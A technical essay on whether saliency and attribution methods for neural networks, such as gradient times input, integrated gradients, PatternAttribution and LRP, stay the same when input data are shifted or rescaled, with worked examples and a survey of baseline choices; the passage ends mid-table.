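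The cat appeared in the maps for gradient times input, for LRP with a zero baseline, and for integrated gradients with either a zero or a black baseline. PatternAttribution was the only attribution method in the test that did not show it.

The formula uses the gradient for one image, so it guarantees the cat only for that image. For any other digit, the scores change by mᵢ times that digit's gradient. Parts of the cat might still be visible, since m contains the drawing, but the signs and sizes of their scores would vary. To deceive a user this way, someone would also need to know the model's gradient and control both the data preparation and the first-layer biases.

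Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that a person looking at the map would notice a cat. They worry more about audio and language models, where people can't easily judge a map by eye, and about misleading maps that nobody intended.

This can easily happen in tabular data. If mᵢ = −xᵢ, the score of feature i is exactly zero, however strongly the model responds to it. Suppose a credit model stores age as the number of years above 40. A 40-year-old applicant's age then gets a score of zero. If the same model stored age in years since birth, with the bias adjusted to match, the score would be 40 times the gradient. Neither encoding looks suspicious, so the problem would be hard to notice.

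### How much the experiments add

The researchers judged the maps by eye, on one small network and one simple dataset. This hardly affects the central claim, because the algebra proves that the gradient stays the same and the product changes by mᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The maps show that the change is visible when the shift is as wide as the whole range of pixel values.

The experiments don't show how much a typical change in data preparation affects the maps of a large model. The effect depends on the size of the shift and the gradient at each feature. A small shift could leave the most important features in the same order, or reorder them if their scores were close. Measuring this would require many images and a numerical comparison of the maps.

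#### A numerical version that is not a replication

In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) objected that the original comparison was only visual, and measured invariance by rank correlation instead. They studied plain and smoothed gradients, without multiplying by the input, on small networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

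If the biases exactly cancel the shift, the plain gradients must have a correlation of 1. Zhou and colleagues report 0.50 in their main results and 0.026 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They suspect the second figure is so low because the network was only 59% accurate, but the cancellation works for a network of any accuracy, even an untrained one.

More likely, their two networks didn't compute the same function. They describe adding a constant to the data but don't mention adjusting the biases. Shifting the data without this adjustment changes which ReLUs are active, and training a second network on the shifted data gives different weights. The gradient can change in either case, so these figures don't contradict the original result.

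#### An automatic check

Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes the shift test among its metrics. The test adds a constant to the inputs (−1 by default), changes the model's bias to compensate, and checks whether the attributions stay the same. It works on images, tables and time series.

The toolkit currently supports only shifts by a single constant value, so it can't reproduce the cat. A method could pass this check and still fail when the shift varies between pixels. The check also gives a yes-or-no answer, which the algebra already provides for gradient times input. It is more useful for methods whose dependence on the input is harder to work out by hand.

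#### Tables of simulated data

The best evidence on how data preparation affects the scores in practice comes from Koenen and Wright's *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024). They simulated data in which the outcome is the sum of a separate effect from each of 12 features, plus random noise. Because they knew every feature's true effect in every case, they could measure how well the scores followed it. They used 1,000 test cases and repeated each setting 200 times.

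For continuous features, they compared three ways of preparing the data:

- leaving the values as they are
- z-scores, which subtract the feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation
- dividing by the feature's largest absolute value, which doesn't move the mean to zero

The networks predicted about equally well with all three. Gradient times input was only slightly worse than methods with an adjustable baseline when the effects were linear. When they were non-linear, its scores became less accurate and less stable, especially if the data had not been centred. Koenen and Wright suggest that without centring, zero is no longer a neutral value for the feature, so the Taylor approximation from zero gets worse. They saw a similar decline when they coded categories as the integers 1, 2, 3 and so on.

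The shift formula helps explain why linear effects were barely affected. If a feature has a constant slope β, shifting it by m adds m · β to its score in every case. Koenen and Wright measured accuracy by correlation, which ignores a constant added to all the scores. With a non-linear effect, the slope varies from case to case, so the added amount varies too.

For example, suppose the effect is x², which equals 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1. The gradient is 2x, so gradient times input gives both cases a score of 2. If the feature is stored as x + 10 and the model is adjusted to give the same outputs, the scores become 9 · (−2) = −18 and 11 · 2 = 22, so two cases with the same effect get large scores of opposite sign.

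Koenen and Wright trained new networks for each kind of data preparation, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of the shift. It still shows that the choice of zero affects how well the scores match known effects, even when nobody designed the shift to produce misleading scores.

### Changing the class scores or the weights instead

Other changes to a model can also alter its explanations without affecting its predictions. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) shift the network's class scores instead of the input. Adding the same amount t to every class score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but if t depends on the image, it adds ∂t/∂xᵢ to the gradient of every class score.

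Lerma and Lucas tried this on VGG19, setting t to 10 times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. They then drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to locate the important regions in a convolutional layer. For photographs containing a soccer ball and a dog, the heatmaps of the altered network highlighted the top left corner instead of the object. The probabilities did not change, and neither did heatmaps computed from them.

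Gradient times input was not tested, but adding an input-dependent term t to the class scores would change its attributions for a class by xᵢ · ∂t/∂xᵢ. The plain gradient would change too, even though it is unaffected by a shift of the input. Shifting the input and adjusting the biases leaves the class scores unchanged, whereas adding t changes the scores themselves, which most attribution methods explain.

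*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) examines gradients with respect to a model's weights. Engineers use these gradients to decide which parts of a transformer to remove. An attention layer's scores depend on the product of its query weights and key weights, so multiplying the query weights by c and dividing the key weights by c leaves the model's outputs unchanged. But this change divides the gradient for the query weights by c and multiplies the gradient for the key weights by c.

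Rescaling in this way changed which attention heads (the parallel units in an attention layer) appeared most important. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, a median of one of the top three heads stayed in the top three after rescaling. In one sentiment classifier, Kim used the gradients to choose 22 heads to remove, once before rescaling and once after. The two choices differed in four heads. The model was 50.92% accurate with the first set removed and 94.84% accurate with the second set removed.

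Rescaling the model's weights in a way that preserves the function it computes doesn't change the gradient with respect to the input. Kim notes that multiplying each weight by its gradient cancels the scaling, and the same is true of input features. If a table lists masses in grams instead of kilograms, the values become 1,000 times larger and their gradients 1,000 times smaller, so gradient times input stays the same. Moving the zero point of the measurement, however, changes gradient times input but not the plain gradient.

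## Is input invariance a fair demand on an explanation?

The algebra proves that a constant shift changes the scores, but it doesn't prove that the change is a fault. For that, Kindermans and colleagues need a further argument:

- The two networks treat every underlying picture alike. For any digit, they produce the same activations and the same output.
- An explanation should depend only on how the model treats the picture.
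- Therefore, the two networks should get the same map for the same picture.

Input invariance extends this conclusion from constant shifts to every transformation of the input. Kindermans and colleagues propose it as an axiom, so they rely on readers finding it plainly desirable. Both premises can be challenged.

### Are the two networks really the same?

A similar-sounding older axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical scores for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by arguing that dividing the credit for an output among the inputs has nothing to do with how the network computes that output. Training can also end at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and the explanation shouldn't depend on which one.

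Input invariance doesn't follow from this axiom, because the shifted network is a different function:

f₂(x) = f₁(x − m)

In the worked example with weights (2, −1), the original neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ and the adjusted one computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 1. If both receive (1, 0.5), they output 1.5 and 2.5. Their outputs match only when the original neuron receives the original input and the adjusted one receives the shifted input.

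Gradient times input satisfies implementation invariance, because the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. Kindermans and colleagues call input invariance a second axiom, so they don't claim that it follows from implementation invariance. But they explain the plain gradient's success by saying that the two networks have "an identical f(x)", which is true only if x stands for the picture and not for the numbers that encode it.

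Kim's experiments with rescaled attention weights do compare two implementations of one function. Kim therefore groups the shift experiment separately, with tests that perturb the input.

A supporter of input invariance could reply that data preparation is part of the model. If p is the stored picture, one system computes f₁(p) and the other computes f₂(p + m). These are the same function of p, so implementation invariance then requires equal maps. Gradient times input meets this requirement as long as it multiplies the gradient by p in both systems, rather than by each network's own input.

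This is a good reply for two engineers who start from the same file. But it doesn't make zero any more meaningful, because the file format is also an encoding. A scanner that recorded the darkness of the ink instead of the brightness of the paper would store white as zero.

### Symmetries of a single model

Later work avoids the problem by keeping the model fixed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) consider models whose output stays the same under certain transformations of the input. One example is a classifier of heartbeat recordings whose output doesn't change when the recording shifts in time, with the end wrapping round to the beginning. A spike that mattered before the shift should still matter after it, so the saliency map should shift too. They call this property equivariance.

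In Crabbé and van der Schaar's framework, the same function receives both inputs, so the objection that the explanations belong to different functions doesn't apply. But the framework represents each symmetry as an invertible linear transformation, which keeps zero fixed, so it doesn't cover a constant shift, which moves zero.

*A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), which covers medical applications, conflates the two demands. It lists input invariance beside implementation invariance and calls it clearly desirable, but illustrates it with an explanation that moves when the image moves. It then cites the results on adding a constant to the input as a study of the same property. Adding a constant to the pixel values doesn't move anything in the picture, so the intuition about moving objects doesn't support demanding invariance to an added constant.

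Gradient times input is equivariant for any symmetry that only rearranges the input's entries. Sliding a recording moves each of its values to a new position. The output is the same for every recording and its slid copy, so the gradients move the same way, and so do the products. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove a general version for gradient-based methods, provided the baseline doesn't change under the symmetry. An all-zero recording meets this condition because it is the same after any rearrangement.

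Equivariance was measured by the average cosine similarity between the map of the transformed input and the transformed map of the original input, where 1 is a perfect match. On models of heartbeats, molecules, 3D shapes and clothing images, methods with random baselines, such as Gradient Shap, could fall short of 1. The choice of baseline therefore matters even for a single model.

They also trained some networks to be almost, but not exactly, unaffected by the transformations. During training, one such model's predictions stayed nearly invariant while the equivariance of its gradients broke down. Two networks that agree on almost every picture could therefore have very different gradients, and the argument for matching maps would not apply to them. The networks of Kindermans and colleagues, however, agree exactly by construction.

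### What zero stands for

It is reasonable to expect an explanation that measures sensitivity to depend only on how the model treats the picture, but a contribution also depends on a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame something for an outcome, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it.

In the experiment on handwritten digits, zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. The first map therefore estimates how the digit's pixels change the class score relative to an all-black image, and the second relative to an all-white image. A network can respond differently to those two images, so the two maps need not match.

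When integrated gradients was tested with a uniform shift, a black baseline passed and a zero baseline failed. The black baseline is the lowest pixel value, so it shifts with the data, while the zero baseline stays fixed. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that this comparison "lacks fairness". When Tan shifted the zero baseline by the same amount as the images, integrated gradients produced the original map again.

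Tan also reports that this didn't work for a cross-shaped shift, and concludes that every baseline fails when the shift varies between pixels. The algebra contradicts this conclusion. If the input and the baseline both move by m, their difference stays the same. Every point on the line between them also moves by m, and f₂ has the same gradient there as f₁ at the original point. Integrated gradients must then give the same scores for any m, including a cross. Perhaps the biases in Tan's network didn't fully cancel the cross, or the baseline didn't receive exactly the same cross as the images.

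### Affine scale invariance

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, propose affine scale invariance, a demand that takes the baseline into account. It requires that a feature's score not depend on its units or zero point, so a temperature should get the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, write it as follows. Let T replace feature i by c·xᵢ + d, where c isn't zero, and leave the other features alone. Then an attribution method A must satisfy

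A(x, x′, f) = A(T(x), T(x′), f ∘ T⁻¹)

The new model, f ∘ T⁻¹, converts the feature back to its old units and then applies f. T converts both the input x and the baseline x′ to the new units. A constant shift is the case c = 1, applied to each feature in turn. For such shifts, affine scale invariance is the input invariance of Kindermans and colleagues with the added condition that the baseline shifts with the data.

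Suppose a model computes y = 0.1·C, where C is the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 20 °C, the output is 2. The same model in Fahrenheit is y = (F − 32)/18. The table also includes kelvins, which change only the zero point, and tenths of a degree Celsius, which change only the unit.

| Encoding | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input | Gradient times (input − freezing point) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
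| Celsius | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Kelvin | 293.15 | 0.1 | 29.3 | 2 |
| Fahrenheit | 68 | 0.056 | 3.78 | 2 |
| Tenths of °C | 200 | 0.01 | 2 | 2 |

Each product is calculated correctly. At 0 °F the model outputs −1.78, so warming from there to 68 °F raises the output by 3.78. At absolute zero the model would output −27.3, so warming from there to 68 °F raises the output by 29.3. The scores differ because they measure the effects of different temperature changes.

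Subtracting the freezing point in each encoding makes the scores agree. A shift cancels in the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and a change of units multiplies this difference by c while dividing the gradient by c. The same is true of any baseline that is transformed along with the data. For example, if the baseline is 0 °F, the score is 3.78 in all four encodings. Affine scale invariance therefore makes the scores consistent but doesn't determine which baseline to use.

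The axiom still has consequences. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider methods that add up gradients along a path from baseline to input on which no feature reverses direction. They prove that integrated gradients is the only one of these methods that satisfies affine scale invariance and gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. In the proof, affine scale invariance forces the path to keep the same shape wherever the baseline and the input lie.

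#### A baseline that the user can't move

Kindermans and colleagues could replace input invariance with affine scale invariance and still fault gradient times input. Under affine scale invariance, the user converts the baseline along with the input, but the formula xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ has no baseline to convert. It measures the input from zero in every encoding, so it fails this fairer test too. Subtracting a chosen baseline from the input first would fix this, but the result would be a different method.

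*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, shows how this can mislead. It subtracted 1 from images containing three frames and adjusted the network to match. Gradient times input and most LRP rules then gave the bodies of the frames a score of zero, as if they did not matter to the decision, and many of the methods highlighted only the frames' edges.

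The study treats this as two separate faults: the methods are sensitive to the shift, and they are "ignorant to zero input". In terms of baselines, the frames scored zero because the shift had made their value the baseline. The picture was therefore compared with one in which every pixel had the same value as a frame. Few users would choose that comparison, and they couldn't tell from the map that they had made it.

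This supports a narrower criticism than the original one. Gradient times input responds to the baseline, which is relevant to any contribution. But data preparation sets that baseline, and the formula doesn't show it. The problem is less serious if the user knows the encoding and can work out what zero stands for.

### Changing the units instead of the zero point

The plain gradient passed the shift test, but the demand for input invariance also covers other transformations. Unlike a shift, multiplying every input by c and dividing the first-layer weights by c changes the gradient and leaves gradient times input the same, as with the masses in grams.

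| Method | New zero point | New units |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Unchanged | Divided by c |
| Gradient times input | Changed | Unchanged |
| Gradient times (input − baseline), with the baseline converted | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The plain gradient is therefore invariant to shifts of the input and gradient times input is invariant to rescaling, but neither is invariant to both. If Kindermans and colleagues had tested rescaling instead of shifting, the plain gradient would have failed and gradient times input would have passed.

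For images, the gradient's failure is usually harmless. Changing the pixel range from 0–1 to 0–255 divides every gradient by 255, and a saliency map that scales its brightness to the largest score looks the same. In a table, each feature can have its own unit. Suppose a credit model adds 0.1 times an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to 0.05 times their age. Income has the larger gradient. If the table lists income in dollars instead, its gradient drops to 0.0001, far below age's 0.05. For an applicant aged 40 with an income of $50,000, gradient times input gives income 5 and age 2 with either unit.

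For a single feature, gradients of 0.1 per degree Celsius and 0.056 per degree Fahrenheit are the same fact in different units, just as a distance can be in miles or kilometres. This doesn't justify ranking several features by their gradients, because the ranking compares quantities in different units, such as "per dollar" and "per year". Nor does it justify the products 2 and 3.78, even for one feature, because converting one into the other requires changing the baseline as well as the units.

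#### Transformations that aren't affine

Kindermans and colleagues want future work to find methods that are reliable "for all possible transformations", which would include curved ones. Suppose a program stores the logarithm of a positive feature, u = ln x, and the model undoes the logarithm before doing anything else. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to u is

∂f/∂u = x · ∂f/∂x

If the new encoding is the logarithm of the old one, the plain gradient in the new encoding equals gradient times input in the old one. The two methods can therefore produce the same numbers, even though the plain gradient passes the shift test and gradient times input fails it. This means the plain gradient can't satisfy input invariance for every transformation.

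Some methods, such as the Baseline Shapley method proposed by Sundararajan and Najmi, come closer to input invariance. Baseline Shapley switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. It runs the model only on mixtures of the input and the baseline, so any reversible re-encoding of single features leaves its scores unchanged, provided the baseline is re-encoded the same way. However, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that the computation needed for exact scores grows exponentially with the number of features.

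### Does the demand conflict with completeness?

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the dispute may be unavoidable, because two intuitive properties of saliency maps contradict each other. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions. Within a region, the same ReLUs are active, so the network is linear there:

f(x) = w·x + b

A map has weak dependence on the input if it depends only on the w and b of the input's region, so all inputs in a region get the same map. The plain gradient has this property because it is w. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, in general, no saliency method can have both weak dependence and completeness.

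If completeness means that the scores add up to the output, it is incompatible with weak dependence unless w is zero. Weak dependence keeps the scores, and therefore their total, fixed throughout a region. The output changes as x moves through that region, so the total can't match it everywhere. Measuring the output from a fixed baseline doesn't change this, because it subtracts the same number at every point.

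Srinivas and Fleuret use a looser definition of completeness, under which a single rule must recover the output from the map and the input. For n features, a region has n weights and a bias, but the map has only n numbers. Two different linear functions must therefore share a map, and no rule can recover the output of both. (This argument assumes that the map varies continuously with the weights and bias. Otherwise, one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits.) Networks without biases are an exception, because the gradient gives w and the output is w·x.

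In a review published by NeurIPS (2019), a machine learning conference, one reviewer pointed out that the paper's original definition made any map complete, because the rule could ignore the map and compute the output from the input alone. In their published response, Srinivas and Fleuret added the condition that the rule must use the map.

#### An example with three points

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and zero otherwise. The table compares three points where both inputs are above 1, using a baseline of zero for integrated gradients.

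| Input | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (3, 1) | (4.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (3, 1) | (6, 2) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (3, 1) | (12, 4) | (10, 6) |

Integrated gradients ranks x₂ first at the first point, ranks the two features equally at the second, and ranks x₁ first at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counterintuitive because the output is more sensitive to x₁ at all three points.

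The same reviewer objected that the function isn't continuous, whereas ReLU networks are. This is easy to repair. The following function is continuous, agrees with theirs in both regions and gives the same scores:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1)

The repaired version also makes integrated gradients look more sensible. At (1.5, 1.5), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 2.5 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3.5, which exactly match the scores. x₂ contributed more because the output rose steeply with it between 0 and 1, although the output is now more sensitive to x₁. This ranking is surprising only if one expects the feature with the larger contribution to have the larger gradient too. The gradient times input scores add up to the output at all three points because the function has no bias term in this region, but they overstate x₁'s contribution because the method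 applies the current slope all the way back to zero.

#### Is input invariance the stronger property?

Srinivas and Fleuret call input invariance a stronger form of weak dependence. If that were right, any method that passed the shift test would have weak dependence, and so could not be complete. Input invariance would then be an unreasonable demand on any method that divides up the output.

PatternAttribution is a counterexample. It passed all the shifts that Kindermans and colleagues tried, including the hand-drawn cat. For a linear neuron with weights w and output y, it gives feature i the score

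wᵢ · aᵢ · y

where the vector a comes from the covariance of the data and w·a = 1. A constant shift doesn't change the covariance. But the scores grow with y, so they vary within a region, and they add up to y. For this neuron, PatternAttribution is both complete and unaffected by the shift.

Weak dependence does not imply input invariance either. A map that gave each feature the score wᵢ + b would be the same throughout a region, so it would have weak dependence. But a constant shift changes b to b − w·m, which would change the map. The two properties are therefore independent, though the plain gradient has both.

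One can therefore reject weak dependence and keep the demand about shifts. Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted that weak dependence is desirable, because it can make an explanation jump when a tiny change in the input crosses into a new region. For example, the plain gradient of ReLU(x − 10) jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes 10. Integrated gradients lacks weak dependence, and its score rises smoothly from zero at that point. It is complete for every baseline, and a constant shift leaves its scores unchanged if the baseline moves with the data.

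## Which choices of baseline remove the dependence on the shift, and what do they cost?

Gradient times input can get the same protection as integrated gradients if it subtracts a baseline x₀ that moves with the data:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

If the baseline shifts by the same constant as the input, their difference doesn't change, so the score stays the same. Many users already subtract such a baseline unintentionally, as part of ordinary data preparation.

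### The baseline hidden in preprocessing

Suppose a file stores a pixel as a number p between 0 and 255, and a program passes the network u = (p − μ)/σ, where μ is the average pixel value and σ the standard deviation. By the chain rule, ∂f/∂u = σ · ∂f/∂p. The product on the preprocessed pixel is therefore

u · ∂f/∂u = (p − μ) · ∂f/∂p

The standard deviation cancels but the mean remains, so multiplying the gradient by the preprocessed pixel measures contributions relative to the mean colour. Multiplying by the raw pixel measures them relative to black. The table shows both products for μ = 120 and a gradient of 0.02 with respect to the raw pixel.

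| Raw pixel value | Score from black | Score from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 120 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.6 | −1.8 |

The dark pixel gets a positive score when the baseline is black and a negative score when the baseline is the average. If the slope is constant, both scores are correct, because each gives the pixel's effect on the class score relative to that baseline.

Ancona and colleagues scaled their photographs to between −1 and 1, so zero is mid-grey there too. Readers therefore need to know the preprocessing to tell which colour a "zero baseline" is.

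The same arithmetic applies to a standardised column in a table. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.1 for every thousand dollars of income, the average income is 50 thousand with a standard deviation of 20 thousand, and an applicant earns 80 thousand. On the raw column, the score is 80 · 0.1 = 8. On the standardised column, the value is 1.5 and the gradient is 2, so the score is 3, which is the effect of earning 30 thousand more than average. Dividing the column by its largest value instead would leave the score at 8, because that changes the units but not the zero point.

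This fits the simulations by Koenen and Wright, in which gradient times input did worse on non-linear effects when the data were not centred. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline also did worse on uncentred data. With the feature means as the baseline, the scores from these two methods closely followed the true effects however the data were scaled. Centring helped gradient times input less. Even on standardised data, its scores correlated only moderately with non-linear effects, because it still uses the slope at a single point.

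A mean baseline also changes what the scores measure. In one of Koenen and Wright's examples, the outcome includes a feature X₂ with a slope of 1 and a mean of 2. When X₂ equals its mean, its contribution is 2 with a zero baseline but 0 with a mean baseline, although the model relies on it just as much.

This matters for anyone who ranks features by the size of their scores. In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and Koenen and Wright checked whether the 10 largest scores in each case belonged to those features. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with mean baselines had significant weaknesses on this test. The plain gradient was nearly perfect for linear effects, because a feature's slope doesn't become zero when its value is average.

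### One number for the whole image, or one for each pixel

Kindermans and colleagues shifted every MNIST pixel by the same amount and tested integrated gradients with two baselines. The attributions stayed the same with a black baseline, which they defined as an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, but changed with a baseline of zeros.

They then added a checkerboard image to every digit and adjusted the biases as before. This time both baselines failed, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. It also appeared for gradient times input and for layer-wise relevance propagation with a zero baseline, but not for PatternAttribution.

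The black baseline failed because it is the same number for every pixel, while the shift can vary from pixel to pixel. Suppose all pixels range from 0 to 1, and the shift adds 0.5 to pixel A and nothing to pixel B. The black baseline, which is the lowest value in the dataset, stays at 0 because pixel B still reaches 0. If pixel A has a value of 1 before the shift and a gradient of 0.4, its gradient times (input − baseline) score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the baseline is pixel A's own mean, say 0.3, the shift raises that mean to 0.8, and the score is 0.7 · 0.4 = 0.28 both before and after the shift.

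| Baseline | Same shift for every pixel | Shift that varies by pixel | Value that always scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Fails | Fails | Whatever the encoding stores as 0 |
| Lowest value in the dataset | Passes | Fails | The lowest stored value |
| Each pixel's own lowest value | Passes | Passes | The darkest value of that pixel |
| Each pixel's own mean | Passes | Passes | The average value of that pixel |

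The mean colour used in ordinary preprocessing is three numbers, one per colour channel, so it can adjust to a colour cast over the whole picture but not to a shift that varies from pixel to pixel, such as a checkerboard.

A black baseline can still be used under a checkerboard shift. Every pixel in MNIST is black in at least some of the digits, so taking the lowest value of each pixel separately gives a black image. After the shift, the same procedure gives the checkerboard, which represents black in the new encoding. The baseline that Kindermans and colleagues called black no longer represented black after the shift.

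They acknowledge that many of the methods would have passed if someone had first normalised the data to counter "this exact transformation", but they consider this a case-by-case solution. That is too pessimistic for constant shifts, because subtracting each pixel's mean, recomputed from whatever data the network receives, counters every such shift. They are right that subtracting the mean doesn't cover other transformations, such as taking logarithms.

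One drawback is that the explanation depends on a dataset as well as a model. If two hospitals use the same network but each takes the mean of its own patients' scans as the baseline, they can get different scores for the same scan. The scores can also change when new patients join the dataset, even though the network hasn't changed.

Another drawback is that the average of many real inputs may not look like any of them. Koenen and Wright point out that feature means don't necessarily follow the distribution of the data. This is mainly a problem for integrated gradients, which runs the network on images between the baseline and the input. Gradient times (input − baseline) never runs the network on the baseline or the images in between, so an odd baseline can't affect the gradient, but the method also misses any changes in the gradient between the baseline and the input.

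### Averaging over many baselines

With any single baseline, a feature whose value equals the baseline gets an integrated gradients score of zero. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes the score as the distance from the baseline times an accumulated gradient, so inputs far from the baseline get more weight. For a pixel that equals the baseline, that distance is zero, whatever the gradient.

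*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) shows that integrated gradients with a black baseline failed to highlight black pixels when applied to Inception v4, an ImageNet classifier. The paper's method, expected gradients, averages attributions over baselines drawn from the dataset, so no single pixel value is forced to have zero attribution.

A random baseline also helps when nobody can say which input value would mean "absent". *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the example of brain recordings, where activity is rarely flat at zero even at rest, and draws its baselines from the recordings themselves. Shifting the recordings by a constant shifts every baseline by the same amount, so the average score stays the same.

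Averaging doesn't help gradient times input, however. The gradient at x doesn't depend on the baseline, so averaging (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ over many baselines gives

(xᵢ − mean of x₀ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is the score with a single mean baseline, so a pixel with an average value still gets zero. Expected gradients can avoid this only because it also computes gradients at points between each baseline and the input, and only if the model is non-linear. The ImageNet demonstration used 200 samples per map, while gradient times input needs one gradient.

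### PatternAttribution: a baseline learned from covariances

PatternAttribution chooses a separate baseline for every neuron and every input. It was the only attribution method to pass every shift that Kindermans and colleagues tried. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues designed it in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) to separate the signal in the data from the distractors.

In the earlier example with inputs x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d and weights (1, −1), gradient times input gave scores of 4 and −3 for s = 1 and d = 3. PatternAttribution replaces the input x with a · y, where y is the neuron's output and a is the direction in which the inputs vary with that output:

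a = cov[x, y] / var(y)

If s and d are uncorrelated, x₁ has covariance var(s) with y, and x₂ has covariance zero. So a = (1, 0), and the scores wᵢ · aᵢ · y are 1 and 0. The implied baseline is x − a · y = (3, 3), which is the disturbance alone.

Adding the same shift m to every input changes neither the covariance nor y, so a · y stays the same and the baseline moves by exactly m. This holds whether m is uniform across pixels, a checkerboard or an image of a cat.

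For neurons followed by a ReLU, the exact cancellation breaks down. Kindermans, Schütt and their co-authors estimate a separate direction for the cases in which the neuron is active, and make it proportional to

E₊[xy] − E₊[x] · E[y]

Replacing x with x + m adds m · (E₊[y] − E[y]), where E₊ is the average over the active cases and E is the average over all cases. This term is not zero for a neuron that is only sometimes active, because y is higher on average in the active cases.

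For example, suppose s takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and d averages zero. The formula correctly gives a = (1, 0). If we add 1 to both inputs, the formula gives (1.6, 0.6), and the scores for y = 1 change from (1, 0) to (1.6, −0.6). The bias needs no adjustment because the weights (1, −1) cancel this shift.

Kindermans and colleagues give the same formula in their paper on shifts, describe the method as invariant by construction, and report identical maps. The differences may have been too small to see, or their code may have averaged y over the active cases too, which would make the cancellation exact.

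PatternAttribution needs data as well as the trained network to estimate the directions. For VGG-16, Kindermans and colleagues estimated them from half of the training images, which took three to four hours on four GPUs. After that, each map takes a single backward pass.

In another test of the maps, patches of 9 by 9 pixels were replaced with their mean colour, starting with the highest-scoring patch. The network's confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, when the ReLU version of PatternAttribution scored the patches. The linear version, which is exactly invariant to shifts, did worse than gradient times input. So a method's invariance to shifts didn't predict how well it found the important patches.

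### The bounded-input rule

The bounded-input rule of layer-wise relevance propagation needs only the lowest and highest possible value of each pixel, lᵢ and hᵢ. As Montavon and colleagues give it, a first-layer neuron j divides its relevance among the pixels in proportion to

xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

where wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and wᵢⱼ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. If xᵢ, lᵢ and hᵢ all shift by mᵢ, the expression changes by

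mᵢ · (wᵢⱼ − wᵢⱼ⁺ − wᵢⱼ⁻) = 0

because every weight is the sum of its positive and negative parts. The activations above the first layer are the same as before, so each first-layer neuron also has the same relevance to divide. The scores therefore stay the same under any constant shift, as long as each pixel's limits move with it.

In the earlier two-layer network with input (1, 2) and limits of 0 and 3, this rule gave scores of 1.25 and 3.75. If we subtract 1 from the inputs and limits and adjust the biases to match, the input becomes (0, 1) and the limits become −1 and 2. The rule still gives 1.25 and 3.75, while the gradient times input scores change from (−1, 6) to (0, 3).

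Montavon and colleagues state the rule for limits on either side of zero. Adding 1 to these inputs would give limits of 1 and 4, both above zero, but the cancellation doesn't depend on that condition.

The rule has no single baseline image, because the baseline at a given pixel may be black for one neuron and white for another. The map therefore does not measure the difference from any one image.

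The expression above also can't be negative, so no pixel can count against the others within one neuron. For table columns with no natural limits, such as income, the user has to take the limits from the data, so one applicant with a very high income can change everyone's scores.

### Storing darkness as well as brightness

Another approach is to change the encoding so that a dark pixel isn't zero. *B-cos Networks* (2022) introduces image classifiers whose output is a linear transform of the input, with weights that depend on the input. A pixel's contribution is therefore its value times a weight, as in gradient times input. With ordinary colour channels, such a network would tend to rely on bright pixels, because they can contribute more. B-cos networks therefore receive six channels per pixel:

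[r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b]

The six numbers always add up to 3, so a black pixel provides as much input as a white one. The encoding also separates colours better. An almost black pixel of (0.001, 0, 0) points in the same direction as pure red, (1, 0, 0), when there are three channels, but in a clearly different direction when there are six. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) keeps the encoding for larger networks.

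The extra channels don't determine the baseline, however. Take a neuron that computes w · r from one colour channel. With r and 1 − r as separate inputs, it can do so in many ways:

| Weight on r | Weight on 1 − r | Bias | Total score of the pixel | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 0 | w · r | Black (r = 0) |
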